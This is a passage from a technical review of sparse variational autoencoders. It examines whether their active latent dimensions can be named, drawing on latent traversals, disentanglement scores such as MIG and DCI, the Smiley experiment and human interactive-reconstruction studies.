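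The two methods could also differ in which images they group together. With 20 pseudo-inputs and 10 classes, the prior can have separate patterns for flat and high-heeled sandals. The alignment term penalises this split because both kinds are labelled "sandal".

The evidence that the dimensions have meanings is a set of selected images. Sangari Abiz and colleagues did not compute a disentanglement score or ask people to name the dimensions without telling them the expected answer. To compare their model with other methods, they show the global attributes that two earlier papers had found in MNIST. This comparison shows that attributes such as thickness were already known, but not that the new model separates them better.

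Their descriptions of dimension 18 show why names for dimensions need testing. In the main text, they write that it projects digits onto the diagonal line y = x and call this rotation, but in the appendix they also mention slant. These are different changes, because rotating a 7 tilts its top bar, while slanting it leaves the bar horizontal. Several people naming the dimension independently might choose different words, or agree on a name that fits a 7 but not an 8.

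Alignment also acts only on the spike probabilities, so it does not determine how the values of the active dimensions divide up the attributes. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports that even with class labels, a sparse encoder's dimensions can be slow to line up with the true factors, and the result can depend heavily on the initial weights.

A mathematical analysis helps to separate the information that identifies a class from the information that describes variation within it. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) considers classes whose codes hardly overlap and lets one class vary along a single direction with variance w². If the decoder noise has variance s² and the KL term has weight β, the best ratio of signal variance to noise variance in the code for this variation is

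w²/(βs²) − 1.

The formula gives a positive ratio only if w² exceeds βs², the same threshold that applied to a whole data set in an ordinary VAE with a linear decoder. A model may therefore recognise every boot as a boot and still omit heel height, if heels vary too little to pass this threshold. The paper also notes that a model can learn a continuous factor without giving it an axis independent of class identity. A dimension named "heel" might then partly encode whether the shoe is a boot or a sandal, and changing that dimension could turn one into the other.

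### Attributes that belong to some classes only

Despite these gaps in the evidence, Sangari Abiz and colleagues have a good reason for wanting class-specific dimensions. Like Tonolini and colleagues, they object that methods such as β-VAE mostly look for factors that all the data share. Few properties vary in the same way for a shirt, a bag and a sandal. A shirt has no heel height, but if the heel dimension is on for every image, the shirt's code still includes a value for it. If the dimension is on only for footwear, a person reading the shirt's code can ignore it.

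Using the same dimensions for all inputs of a class also saves work in naming them. Otherwise, someone who has named the active dimensions for one boot may have to start again with the next. If all boots use the same six dimensions, six names may be enough for the whole class. Each name still has to be checked on several boots, but the same dimensions are active for all of them.

The stronger claim, that disentanglement methods fail to capture such attributes, does not hold in general. *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (2019) used DIP-VAE, a disentanglement method that does not aim for sparsity, on Fashion-MNIST. The researchers split the data into clothes and shoes, learned features for each, and selected four latent dimensions, which corresponded to sleeve length, waist size, shoe mass and heel length. The evidence was again a set of traversals, and the split used the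 labels, so the result does not show that one such model could find all four attributes in the mixed data. It does show that training on separate categories is a simple alternative to an alignment penalty, at least when the categories are known in advance. Mathieu and colleagues' dimension for trouser legs came from the mixed data without labels.

A more basic difficulty with alignment is that many attributes are present in only some members of a class. The argument for alignment uses the example of dogs, which all have ears of some shape, but only some bags have handles and only some 7s have a crossbar. Ideally, the dimension for a crossbar would be on only for the 7s that have one, but the alignment term penalises every pair of 7s that differ in this way.

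Suppose half of the 7s have a crossbar. As in the earlier example, encoding the crossbar improves reconstruction by 20 nats, and the KL term rises by 6.9 nats for each image whose crossbar dimension is on. If the dimension is on only for 7s with a crossbar, half the pairs of 7s differ in whether it is on, and the average alignment penalty is 0.35λ. Keeping the dimension on for every 7 removes this penalty but adds 6.9 nats for each 7 without a crossbar, or about 3.5 nats per 7 on average. With classes of equal size, this gives the lower loss once λ exceeds about 10.

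The code then still contains the crossbar, but only in the dimension's value. The dimension's spike probability no longer indicates whether a particular 7 has a crossbar, so the dimension fails the test that it be active only when its attribute is present. If encoding the crossbar improved reconstruction by only 10 nats, a strong penalty (λ above about 4.5) would make it best to switch the dimension off for every 7, which would remove the crossbar from the code.

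Merging duplicates requires a much smaller λ. If half of the boots encode heel height in dimension A and the other half in dimension B, moving all of them to A can leave reconstruction and the KL term unchanged. Any positive λ then favours the merge at the optimum, though training may not reach it. A small λ might therefore remove duplicates but keep a dimension that switches on when a 7 has a crossbar, while a large λ would remove both. Heat maps of class averages look tidier in both cases, so they are a poor guide to choosing λ. One could instead label the 7s that have crossbars and check whether any dimension's spike probability still distinguishes them from other 7s.

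### Reserving dimensions for a label

Labels can also determine in advance which latent dimensions store an attribute. *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders* (Klys, Snell and Zemel, 2018) describes the conditional subspace VAE, which has two latent dimensions for each yes-or-no label, such as "wears glasses", and a shared set of dimensions for everything else.

The prior for the two reserved dimensions depends on the label. It is a narrow Gaussian centred on (0, 0) for one label value and a wider one centred on (3, 3) for the other. The paper's formula and explanation are inconsistent about which value goes with which Gaussian, but its image edits use the wider region for faces that have the labelled attribute, such as glasses. Faces without glasses therefore have almost the same values in these two dimensions, much as if the dimensions were inactive, while the values for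 faces with glasses can vary with style.

A second network learns to predict the label from the shared dimensions, and the encoder learns to make this prediction fail. This discourages the model from also storing the label in the shared dimensions. The alignment loss has no such safeguard, so information about heels could also end up in dimensions that are active for other reasons.

On photographs of celebrities, different points in the region reserved for glasses produced different rims and kinds of sunglasses, and points in the region for facial hair produced moustaches and beards of varying thickness. Klys and colleagues changed the attributes of test images and used a classifier to check whether the edited images matched the new label. The table compares their model with an ordinary VAE and a conditional VAE, which passes the label itself to the decoder.

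| Model | Glasses | Facial hair | Facial expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 25.0% | 49.8% | 19.1% |
| Conditional VAE | 96.0% | 88.9% | 63.0% |
| Conditional subspace VAE | 99.6% | 97.8% | 76.2% |

These figures measure control over a labelled attribute, not whether each of the two reserved dimensions has its own meaning. Klys and colleagues also point out that a poor image can still pass the classifier's test.

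Each face is labeled separately for glasses, so the model can treat them as present in some faces and absent from others. The alignment loss discourages this kind of difference within a class. But someone has to choose the attribute and label the training images before the model can reserve dimensions for it. The label also applies only to the pair of dimensions as a whole, so a person still has to work out whether either one separately controls the rims or the tint of the lenses.

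## Changing one active dimension and looking at the result

Researchers run a latent traversal to see how a latent dimension affects the output, changing that dimension and looking at what the decoder produces. A spike probability or a label can indicate only when the dimension is in use. The result of a traversal depends on choices that are hard to see in the finished pictures, such as the range of values and the inputs.

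### Running a traversal

A careful traversal has six steps:

1. Encode an input and fix its code. In a spike-and-slab model, this means using the mean of each slab and deciding once which dimensions are on, for example those with γ above 0.5.
2. List the active dimensions for this input.
3. Pick one of them and find the range of values it takes across the data, counting only inputs for which it is on.
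4. Decode the code at several evenly spaced values within that range.
5. Repeat with many other inputs, chosen at random before looking at any results.
6. Record every attribute that changes, including those that nobody expected to change.

If the model redrew its random switches for each picture, the pictures would differ for reasons unrelated to the dimension under test, so the code has to stay fixed. Lu and colleagues point out that active and inactive dimensions in an ordinary VAE look similar in any single sample, so the list of active dimensions has to come from the encoder's σ.

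The range of the traversal should be taken only from inputs for which the dimension is active. Suppose a dimension for hat width is zero for bare heads and between 1 and 3 for heads with hats. No input has a value between 0 and 1, so a third of a traversal from 0 to 3 would consist of codes that the encoder never produces. If the values for hats lay on both sides of zero, a traversal from a narrow hat to a wide one would pass through the code for "no hat".

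To avoid the drawbacks of a single fixed range, Lang and colleagues centred the range on each input's own mean and set its width either to a constant or to a multiple of the encoder's σ. Using a multiple of σ can make an active dimension look weak. If σ is 0.1, three standard deviations on each side cover only 0.6 units, although the dimension's values across the data might run from −2 to 2, a span of 4 units. For small changes, the variance of the output grows with the square of the range, so the shorter traversal would give a variance about 44 times smaller than the full span would.

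Their method also replaces visual inspection with a measurement. It calculates the variance of each output feature along the traversal, then averages it over many inputs and several training runs. Since the numbering of dimensions changes between runs, the method matches dimensions that affect the same features before averaging across runs. The result is a table with a row for each latent dimension and a column for each feature. A dimension that affects several features has several large entries in its row.

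For images, a simpler method is to subtract one decoded image from another. *Exploring Latent Pathways* (2024), which applies a VAE to autonomous driving, notes that inspecting dimensions by hand becomes impractical when there are many. Its automated tool moves each dimension up and down by two standard deviations and subtracts one of the two decoded images from the other. The difference shows even faint changes, but it misses any attribute that changes halfway through the range and then returns to its starting value.

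### Switching on a dimension that was off

Changing the value of an active dimension leaves the set of active dimensions the same, so the decoder has usually been trained on similar codes. Switching on an inactive dimension creates a different set. If 6 of 60 dimensions are active for each image, there are about 50 million possible sets, while Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images. Most sets therefore never occur in training, and the ELBO doesn't constrain what the decoder outputs for them.

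A decoder can fail on a new combination of inputs even when the inputs are perfectly disentangled. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to draw a single blurred spot at a given horizontal and vertical position. They left out all images with a spot in the central region, although each horizontal and vertical position still occurred in other combinations. Given a central position, the decoders typically drew several spots. They found that the networks were superimposing memorised images, some with the right horizontal position and others with the right vertical position.

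Other decoders handle such gaps better. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) describes a VAE whose decoder copies the code to every position in the image and appends that position's coordinates. Trained on images of circles, none of them in the middle, the model still represented positions in the gap almost perfectly, while a VAE with a standard convolutional decoder had a highly entangled latent space. Liang and colleagues also got good results for unseen combinations when they made their network convert each coordinate into a pattern in the image, or added suitable training examples.

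If switching on a dimension produces a distorted picture, the decoder may lack training on that combination of active dimensions, and the dimension may still have a clear meaning for inputs that normally use it. One can check by searching the training data for inputs whose codes contain the same combination. If there are none, the distortion is weak evidence about what the dimension means.

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) tests its models by replacing one latent value of a source image with the corresponding value from a target image. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn rooms, this changed the colour of the floor or a wall and left the other factors intact. The replacement value is always realistic, but its combination with the source image's other latent values may still be new.

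### Faces and clothes

Tonolini and colleagues trained their variational sparse coding model, with 300 latent dimensions, on 100,000 CelebA photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They encoded test images, altered individual active dimensions and decoded the results. In their examples, one dimension controlled the position of the lighting, another the smile and a third the fringe. They write that "several" of the dimensions in use controlled interpretable aspects of the images.

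In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST with 60 latent dimensions, researchers encoded a T-shirt and a shirt, then altered two dimensions that were active for both. One controlled the width of the arms and the other the height of the shoulders. They then took two dimensions that were active for only one of the garments and switched them on and off in the T-shirt's code. One added long sleeves, and the other buttons and a collar.

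These pictures are better evidence than separate traversals because they show all four combinations of the two switches. But they are a favourable case, since the decoder had already learned to draw tops with long sleeves, buttons and collars from the jumpers and shirts in Fashion-MNIST. Switching on a dimension for heel height in the T-shirt's code would have been a harder test.

*SC-VAE* (Xiao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses an encoder that turns a face into a vector of 256 numbers and a second network that describes this vector as a weighted sum of a few of 512 fixed patterns. The decoder then draws the face from the sum. Despite its name, the model has no random code and no KL term, so it is closer to a sparse autoencoder than to a VAE. The researchers used 256-by-256-pixel images from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs, and reported that 10 of the 512 weights controlled interpretable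 attributes.

The fixed patterns were expected to help with disentanglement because they are orthogonal, or at right angles to each other. However, a 256-dimensional space has room for at most 256 orthogonal patterns, so some of the 512 must overlap. Changing one weight can then have the same effect on the decoder's input as changing several others. Even fully orthogonal patterns would not guarantee separate attributes in the picture, because the decoder is nonlinear.

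In their 2024 conference paper, *Enforcing Sparsity on Latent Space for Robust and Explainable Representations*, Li and Han develop the encoder-free model from their 2022 preprint, *Learning Sparse Latent Representations for Generator Model*. The search for an image's code starts with all values at zero and balances reconstruction error against a sparse prior. Inactive values end up near zero but not exactly at it, so which dimensions count as active depends on a cut-off. For their maps of clothing classes, they set it at 0.3, up from 0.2 in the preprint.

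The CelebA model had 800 latent dimensions and produced 64 by 64 pixel images. In the published traversals, one dimension adds or removes a beard and another changes the smile. The traversals in the preprint showed glasses and a smile.

| Study | Data | Image size | Latent dimensions | Dimensions shown with a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonolini and colleagues | CelebA | 32 × 32 | 300 | 3 |
| Tonolini and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28 | 60 | 4 |
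| Xiao and colleagues | FFHQ | 256 × 256 | 512 | 10 |
| Li and Han | CelebA | 64 × 64 | 800 | 2 |

None of these papers states how many dimensions the researchers examined or how many they could not name, so the success rate is unknown. It could be higher than the table suggests, since many of the remaining dimensions may have been inactive. The pictures show that sparse models can have dimensions with recognisable effects, but not that a typical active dimension has one.

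Such pictures can also be produced without sparse codes. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* includes traversals of clothes in which three dimensions control "gender", heel height and the width of the upper part. Its model favours sparse connections between latent dimensions and outputs instead of sparse codes, and the paper reports that sparsity in the latent values "often underperforms".

### Why a convincing row of pictures can mislead

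Choosing which dimensions to show can make a code look more readable than it is. Suppose a researcher inspects 100 dimensions with no consistent meaning, and each has a 5% chance of looking clean on the chosen face. About five will look clean, which is enough to fill a figure. A reader can judge the result only if the paper also gives the number of dimensions examined.

The choice of inputs also matters. The supplement to *SC-VAE* shows each named weight on five faces. Even if a researcher picks five faces at random and doesn't see a given side effect, it could still occur on up to 45% of faces, at 95% confidence. With 100 random faces and no side effect, that limit falls to 3%.

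Some traversals also go beyond the data. The usual range of −3 to 3 is too wide for dimensions whose values have a standard deviation far below 1, so *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* instead took the lowest and highest values in a batch of 128 images and multiplied them by 1.5. If the values follow a bell curve centred on zero, the largest of 128 is typically about 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, so the traversal extends to about 3.9 standard deviations. Only about one image in 10,000 has a value that extreme, so the pictures at the ends may show how the decoder handles unfamiliar codes. Liang and colleagues found that networks trained to rotate digits superimposed memorised images when they had to produce angles outside the training range or in a gap within it.

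The side effects of changing one dimension are harder to see in small images. One pixel in a 32 by 32 face covers the same area as 64 pixels in a 256 by 256 version, so a slight change around the eyes may be lost within a single pixel. Higher resolution doesn't help if the decoder is inaccurate. The version of SC-VAE that produced the edited faces had a reconstruction score of 17.25 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14% of the range from black to white. The most accurate version had an error of about 2%, but it used 1,024 codes per image, one for each small region. Lighting or a smile would probably involve many of those codes, so no single weight would control it.

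People usually name a dimension once they have seen its traversal, and they tend to name it for the most visible change. The name can also imply more than the images show. An image of a garment can show a different cut, but "gender" is an inference about who wears it. Sangari Abiz and colleagues' dimension for "rotation", which they also described as slant, has a similar problem. A stricter procedure is to write down a name after a few traversals, use it to predict how changing the dimension will affect new inputs, and then decode the results to check.

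The effect of changing one dimension can also depend on which others are active. A dimension that controls the fringe may have no visible effect when another dimension has added a hat that covers it. Repeating the traversal with a second dimension set to different values can reveal such interactions. Sparsity reduces the number of pairs to test, from 1,770 when all 60 dimensions are active to 15 when only 6 are.

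Researchers can also check an edit without labels by encoding the decoded picture again. If they changed only dimension 10 but the new code also differs in dimension 22, the edit probably affected more than one property. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021) develops measurements of this kind, which quantify how much a change to the code affects the meaningful content of the sample. Its experiments used artificial data sets, and according to the paper, some of its tools do not scale well to large latent spaces. Such a check also misses any side effect that does not change the encoder's output.

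### A "sleeve length" dimension that also changes width

Measuring decoded pictures can show that a dimension was given the wrong name. Suppose a sparse VAE trained on pictures of clothes has a dimension that is active for upper garments, with values between 1 and 3. A researcher decodes a T-shirt with this dimension set to five different values, sees the sleeves grow and calls the dimension "sleeve length". She then measures three attributes in each picture, counting partly grey pixels at the edges as fractions of a pixel.

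| Value of the dimension | Sleeve length (pixels) | Chest width (pixels) | Body length (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 10.0 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 10.5 | 18 |
| 2.0 | 10 | 11.0 | 18 |
| 2.5 | 13 | 11.5 | 18 |
| 3.0 | 16 | 12.0 | 18 |

The chest widens by only one pixel on each side, which is easy to miss while the sleeves grow by 12 pixels. The variances along the traversal are 22.5 for sleeve length, 0.625 for chest width and 0 for body length. Chest width accounts for less than 3% of the total, so it looks negligible by this measure.

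But garments differ much more in sleeve length than in width. Suppose the standard deviation across the data is 5 pixels for sleeve length and 1 pixel for chest width. The traversal then changes sleeve length by 2.4 standard deviations and width by 2.0. Dividing each attribute's variance across the traversal by its variance in the data gives 0.9 for sleeve length and 0.625 for width. By this measure, the dimension controls width almost as strongly as it controls sleeve length.

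When a dimension that lengthens sleeves also widens the garment, the widening may reflect a pattern in the data. If long-sleeved garments also tend to be wider, one dimension that encodes both can improve reconstruction with a smaller KL penalty than two separate ones. The name "sleeve length" is still incomplete, because someone who changes the dimension only to get longer sleeves also gets a wider garment.

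Finally, the researcher repeats the traversal on 200 garments chosen at random and groups them by whether a second dimension, for the collar, is on. The chest widens by an average of 1.0 pixel per unit of the "sleeve length" dimension on garments without a collar, but by only 0.2 pixels per unit, or 0.4 pixels over the whole range, on garments with one. If she had tested only shirts with collars, she would probably have kept the name "sleeve length".

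## Scoring dimensions against known factors and testing them on people

In the sleeve-length example, the researcher found the hidden change in width by measuring decoded pictures. Artificial data sets make this measuring unnecessary, because the program that draws each image also records the factors behind it. Researchers can then compare every latent dimension with every factor and summarize the comparison as a score. The score doesn't show whether a person can name or use a dimension, but a few studies have tested this on people directly.

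### Measuring sparsity

The simplest measure of sparsity is the average number of active dimensions per input. It needs a cut-off, such as γ above 0.5 in a spike-and-slab model. The Hoyer score, which runs from 0 to 1, needs no cut-off but depends on the sizes of the values as well as how many are nonzero. A code with 6 equal nonzero values out of 60 scores 0.79. If one of the six is ten times as large as each other nonzero value, the score rises to 0.93, although a reader still has six dimensions to interpret.

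Neither measure shows what the active dimensions encode.

### A small code scored by hand

The most direct comparison is a correlation matrix, with a row for each factor, a column for each dimension and the absolute correlation in each cell. It captures only straight-line relationships. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) tested models on dSprites, a data set of small white shapes that differ in outline, size, rotation and position. In the best models, the dimension for rotation had two peaks per full turn for ovals and four for squares, because those shapes look the same at several angles. Such a dimension follows the visible rotation closely, but its correlation with the recorded angle can be near zero.

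The same paper introduced the mutual information gap (MIG), which avoids this problem. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the shape of the relationship. For each factor, one finds the two dimensions with the most information about it, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy (the total uncertainty about it). MIG is the average of these gaps over all factors.

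Eastwood and Williams proposed DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) in 2018. To compute the scores, one trains a model to predict each factor from the code and records how important each dimension is for each prediction. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025), a survey of autoencoders for language, describes the scores as follows. Disentanglement is 1 if a dimension matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. Completeness is 1 if a single dimension predicts a factor and 0 if all dimensions contribute equally. Informativeness is the prediction error, so lower is better.

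The table shows an invented code for handwritten digits. Each cell in the four middle columns gives the share of a factor's entropy that one dimension removes. The same numbers also serve as the DCI importances, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Factor | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Gap | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Slant | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
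| Width | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Height | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Disentanglement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | | |

MIG is (0.8 + 0 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.50. A dimension's disentanglement is 1 minus the entropy of its column, after the column is scaled to add up to 1. The logarithms are to base 4 because there are four factors. Dimension 4's importance is split equally between width and height, so its entropy is log₄ 2 = 0.5 and its disentanglement is also 0.5. Weighting the four dimensions by their total importance gives 0.79 for the whole code. The same calculation on the rows gives an average completeness of 0.88.

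MIG falls because dimensions 2 and 3 both encode slant, although each would look clean in a traversal. Dimension 4 does not lower MIG, even though a person would probably find it the hardest to name, since it changes width and height together. DCI disentanglement falls because of dimension 4 and not because of the repeated slant, which makes it closer to the requirement that changing a dimension should change only one attribute. Because MIG does not register dimensions that mix factors, *GDLAM* (2026), a paper on training robots, reports it together with a separate check that each dimension is informative about at most one factor. In practice MIG and DCI disentanglement often rank models similarly, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found that they agreed more closely than other pairs of metrics on dSprites.

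### Very sparse codes with bad scores

If the two dimensions that each mix thickness and slant are the only active ones out of 60, and their values are equal in size, the Hoyer score is 0.94. If each dimension also has the same amount of information about both factors, every gap is zero and so is MIG. DCI disentanglement is also zero. Completeness is still 0.83, because its formula counts the 58 unused dimensions among those that could have contributed.

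A model that uses a single active dimension as a lookup table is even sparser, with a Hoyer score of exactly 1. The value of that dimension determines every factor, and no other dimension carries information, so MIG and completeness are also 1. Only the disentanglement score, which is 0, shows that the dimension mixes all the factors. MIG alone is therefore not enough for comparing sparse models.

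### The Smiley experiment

Standard benchmarks do not offer data whose attributes can be absent, so Tonolini and colleagues created the Smiley data set to test variational sparse coding on such data. Each image is a black-and-white face drawn as a filled circle with a radius of 10 pixels. Eyes, mouth, hat and bow tie each appear independently with probability 0.5. When an attribute is present, several normally distributed source variables determine its exact form.

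| Attribute | Source variables | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 3 | Vertical position, separation, radius |
| Mouth | 5 | Position (2), height, length, vertical position of the corners |
| Hat | 6 | Position (2), height and width of each of its two rectangles |
| Bow tie | 4 | Position (2), height, width |

This makes 18 source variables. Tonolini and colleagues trained their models on 60,000 faces, encoded 20,000 new ones and computed the absolute correlation between each source variable and each latent dimension. They compared variational sparse coding with β-VAE and with β-TCVAE, a variant that penalises statistical dependence between the dimensions. Each model had 18, 40, 50 or 60 latent dimensions. They set α to a low value, 0.01, in the sparse model so that it would activate only the dimensions it needed. For β-VAE, they tried values of β from 1 to 50 and kept the one with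 the clearest correlation matrix.

With 18 dimensions, β-VAE had appreciable correlations with the source variables, and variational sparse coding had a clearer pattern. The difference was much larger with 60 dimensions. β-VAE spread the information over so many dimensions that none correlated well with any source variable, and β-TCVAE deteriorated in a similar way as dimensions were added. Variational sparse coding used 20 dimensions and left the other 40 inactive for nearly every face. Its correlation matrix was nearly block-diagonal, with one group of dimensions correlating with the hat variables, another with the mouth variables, and so on. Each group had about as many dimensions as its attribute had source variables.

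This is the best evidence that variational sparse coding can separate attributes even when their number isn't specified. However, the blocks separate the hat from the mouth, not the hat's height from its width. Several dimensions in the hat block may each mix several hat variables, because information can move between dimensions that switch on together without making the code less sparse. A reader could label such a dimension "hat" but not necessarily "hat height". The colour scale of the published correlation matrices ends at 0.6, and a dimension with that correlation accounts for only 36% of a variable's variance in a straight-line fit.

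Some of the source variables may also be nearly invisible in the images. The horizontal position of the bow tie has a standard deviation of a quarter of a pixel. If the program rounds positions to whole pixels, only about one bow tie in 20 moves. No model can recover the rest of the variation from the images, so the close match between 20 dimensions and 18 source variables is partly a coincidence.

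The data also suit the model unusually well. Four binary attributes make 16 combinations, and the model's prior had 20 pseudo-inputs, enough to give each combination its own pattern of active dimensions. Thirty binary attributes would make about a billion combinations.

Tonolini and colleagues did not report MIG or DCI, and MIG would have needed adjusting for attributes that are sometimes absent. Suppose half the faces have hats, hat height has four equally likely values when there is a hat, and "no hat" counts as a fifth value. Hat height then has an entropy of 1.39 nats. An ideal dimension for hat width is zero whenever there is no hat, so it also indicates whether a hat is present, which removes 0.69 nats of the uncertainty about hat height. Even a perfect sparse code would have a gap of only 0.5 for hat height. Computing the score only from faces with hats avoids this problem. Correlations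 can have a similar bias if absent attributes count as zero, because a dimension that only registers the hat's presence could then correlate with all six hat variables.

Results for sparse codes are mixed on benchmarks where every factor is always present. In *Improving Disentangled Representation Learning with the Beta Bernoulli Process*, Gyawali, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a VAE with an on/off mask for each input, based on the Indian buffet process, and obtained a higher MIG than β-VAE on dSprites. They attribute the gain to a more flexible distribution over codes, which reduces the conflict between keeping dimensions independent and reconstructing the image. Their explanation does not involve sparsity itself. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* reports weaker results for sparse latent values, including lower DCI scores on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars.

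### Sparse codes for sentences

*Learning Sparse Sentence Encoding without Supervision* tests whether sparse VAEs also work for text. The researchers used Yelp reviews in five sentiment classes, Yahoo questions on ten topics, and DBpedia entries in 14 categories. Their model extends the spike-and-slab code by first drawing each dimension's probability of being off from a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and then drawing the latent value. The Beta prior's two parameters set the sparsity level.

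They measured sparsity with the same rescaled Hoyer score as Mathieu and colleagues. Changing the two parameters reliably raised or lowered the average score. They found no setting at which Mathieu and colleagues' mixture prior gave a steady level of sparsity on text.

They then froze the encoders and trained small classifiers on the codes. The classifiers were mostly about as accurate with sparse codes as with dense ones. With 32 latent dimensions, the new model was slightly less accurate than the dense VAE on Yelp, but with 768 dimensions the difference nearly disappeared. This test measures whether the code contains information about the class. A classifier can combine many dimensions to find that information, so high accuracy does not mean any single dimension is readable.

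The researchers marked each dimension as active or inactive for every sentence and averaged the marks by class. With 32 dimensions, the averages differed between classes for DBpedia and Yahoo but not for Yelp. This may be because word frequencies differ most between classes in DBpedia and least in Yelp, where four-star and five-star reviews contain much the same words. With 768 dimensions, the Yelp classes also had different patterns. The set of active dimensions thus reflected a property that people recognise when that property strongly affected the wording, or when the code had many more dimensions. The researchers did not try to name individual dimensions.

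### What collapsed in the 2026 sparsification study

In March 2026, Roy, Misra and Singh reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, reporting a "catastrophic interpretability collapse" as they made a network sparser. They attached an SAE with 8,192 units to a layer of 4,096 values inside the VAE's encoder and made the SAE's activity sparse, while the VAE's latent code kept 10 ordinary dimensions throughout. For each image, only the k most active units could pass on their values, and they lowered k from 500 to 50 over 50 epochs. In a second version, they replaced this limit with a growing penalty on the units' absolute values.

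They called a unit dead if it was active for fewer than one image in 1,000, and highly specialised if its mutual information with at least one factor exceeded 0.5. The second definition is lenient, because a unit that exceeds this threshold for two factors also qualifies. No people took part in the evaluation. The table adds a column, not in the paper, that shows specialised units as a share of live units.

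| Data and method | Dead units | Specialised units | Share of live units | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, k = 500 | 4.8% | 905 | 11.6% | – |
| Shapes3D, k = 50 | 62.7% | 328 | 10.7% | 0.18 |
| Shapes3D, penalty | 90.6% | 86 | 11.2% | 0.17 |
| dSprites, k = 50 | 34.4% | 1,188 | 22.1% | 0.14 |
| dSprites, penalty | 41.7% | 479 | 10.0% | 0.23 |

On Shapes3D, most units died, and another 100 epochs of training revived hardly any, but the remaining units were about as likely to be specialised as before. The 86 specialised units that remained under the penalty still outnumber the 57 possible values of the dataset's six factors combined. Dead units also leave a reader with less to interpret. The results support the narrower claim that strong sparsity leaves much of an oversized SAE unused.

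The paper's figures for dSprites are inconsistent. One table lists 1,188 specialised units at k = 50, while another lists 1,188 at k = 500 and 328 at k = 50. The extra training started from about 1,188 units, which suggests that the first table is right and that 328 is the Shapes3D figure in the wrong column. If so, the paper has no clear evidence that the number of specialised units on dSprites fell before the extra training, when it roughly halved.

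MIG stayed stable while units died, which Roy and colleagues find paradoxical, but they measured it on the VAE's 10 latent dimensions, and the limit on active units did not apply to those. Their scores were also low compared with other work. The representation with a MIG of 0.18 on Shapes3D had little disentanglement to lose, since *Variantional autoencoder with decremental information bottleneck for disentanglement* (2023) reports an average of 0.42 for β-VAE on that dataset. On dSprites, the same paper reports an average of 0.17 for β-VAE, and the best individual models from 2018 reached 0.50 to 0.53.

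### Asking people to use the dimensions

All these scores need known factors, and none involves a human reader. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, designed a test that needs only a decoder and a person. The participant sees a starting image, a target image and a slider for each latent dimension, and moves the sliders until the decoded image matches the target closely enough. Participants may skip a target after 30 to 45 seconds. Someone who understands the dimensions should know which slider to move and in which direction.

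The researchers first used two data sets with known factors, dSprites and Sinelines (curves that each combine a straight line with a wave). They compared three five-dimensional models: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a "true" model whose dimensions were the factors themselves. They recruited 90 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 15 for each combination of data set and task. A second experiment, on MNIST, had 105 participants, 15 for each model. The models included InfoGAN, which learns without an encoder of the usual kind, β-TCVAE, and a version of β-TCVAE trained with digit labels. Thirteen students also did the tasks while thinking aloud.

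| Data | Model, 5 dimensions | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Targets reached | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1 | 1 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1 | 1 | 83% | 4.0 |
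| MNIST | Autoencoder | – | – | 38% | 5.6 |
| MNIST | VAE | – | – | 40% | 5.9 |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | – | – | 51% | 5.7 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | – | – | 62% | 5.0 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE with labels | – | – | 73% | 3.4 |

Where the factors were known, people did better with models that had higher disentanglement scores, which is some evidence that the scores measure something relevant to people. But the VAEs for dSprites and Sinelines had the same DCI score, and participants rated the dSprites one as much harder. A student found that two of its sliders each moved the shape diagonally, so both dimensions mixed horizontal and vertical position. The Sinelines VAE had separate sliders for the line's slope and height. On MNIST, an ordinary VAE was hardly better than an autoencoder.

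Ross and colleagues also tried a task closer to the usual way of reading dimensions. Participants saw a row of traversal pictures, or examples with low, medium and high values, and had to judge the value of one dimension in a new image. The task did not reliably distinguish the models. On Sinelines, people who saw examples were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. The students said they had matched pictures by eye without working out what the dimension meant. Rows of traversal pictures may therefore be a weaker test of understanding than they appear in papers.

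The ten students in the MNIST study labeled dimensions more consistently for better models. For one dimension of the model with digit labels, they wrote "Rotation", "rotate" and "LR Skew", the same confusion between rotation and slant as in the work of Sangari Abiz and colleagues. For dimensions of β-TCVAE, the labels often described one digit turning into another.

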